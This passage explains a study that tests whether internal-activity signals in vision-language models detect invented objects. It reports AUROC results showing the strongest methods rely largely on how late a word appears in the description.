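If a model's internal activity showed that an object was absent while the model was describing it, that would be more direct evidence of a gap between its internal state and its words. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen and colleagues tested seven methods that use internal activity to detect invented objects. They had six open models describe 5,000 COCO images and used CHAIR to label each object as real or invented.

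The table gives each method's AUROC, the probability (in percent) that it rates a random invented object as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would give 50. When Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object, moving it closer to the start of the description, the methods often gave it a lower suspicion score. The last column shows, for LLaVA-1.5-13B, an estimate of how much of this drop was due to the word's position rather than the content of the deleted sentences.

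| Method | What it uses | Average AUROC | Fall due to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | How unlikely the word was | 70.3 | No fall |
| Entropy | Uncertainty about the next word | 71.9 | No fall |
| Contextual Lens | Similarity between the word and image patches | 73.2 | 20% |
| Internal Confidence | How strongly the image patches alone predict the object | 76.2 | No fall |
| GLSim | Similarity to image patches and to the prompt | 79.5 | 67% |
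| Prelim Attention Score | Attention to earlier words in the description | 81.2 | 98% |
| Summed Visual Attention Ratio | Attention to image patches | 81.3 | 93% |
| Word position only | How late the word comes | 79.7 | – |

Flagging words that come late in a description detects invented objects almost as well as the best method, because models tend to invent more objects toward the end. The two methods with the highest scores rely heavily on this pattern. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, they lost little accuracy when Chen and colleagues kept the description but replaced the photograph with a blank grey image. Both fell nearly to chance when the model had to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first. A high AUROC from these methods is therefore poor evidence that the model registers an object as absent.

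The signals contain some information beyond position. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the best method scored 79.3, compared with 73.9 for position alone. Combining all seven methods with position raised the AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-13B from about 83 to 89. But a program that learns to recognise invented objects from labelled examples may be using information that the model doesn't use when it writes.

Internal Confidence comes closest to measuring what the model sees because it uses only the image patches. Its average of 76.2 means that the image features usually support a real object more strongly than an invented one. In about 24 percent of pairs of real and invented objects, the invented object has stronger support, so those errors look more like sincere misperception. In the other pairs, the text may contradict the image features, but weak visual support for a remote control could mean either that the model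 represents it as absent or that it has no clear representation either way.
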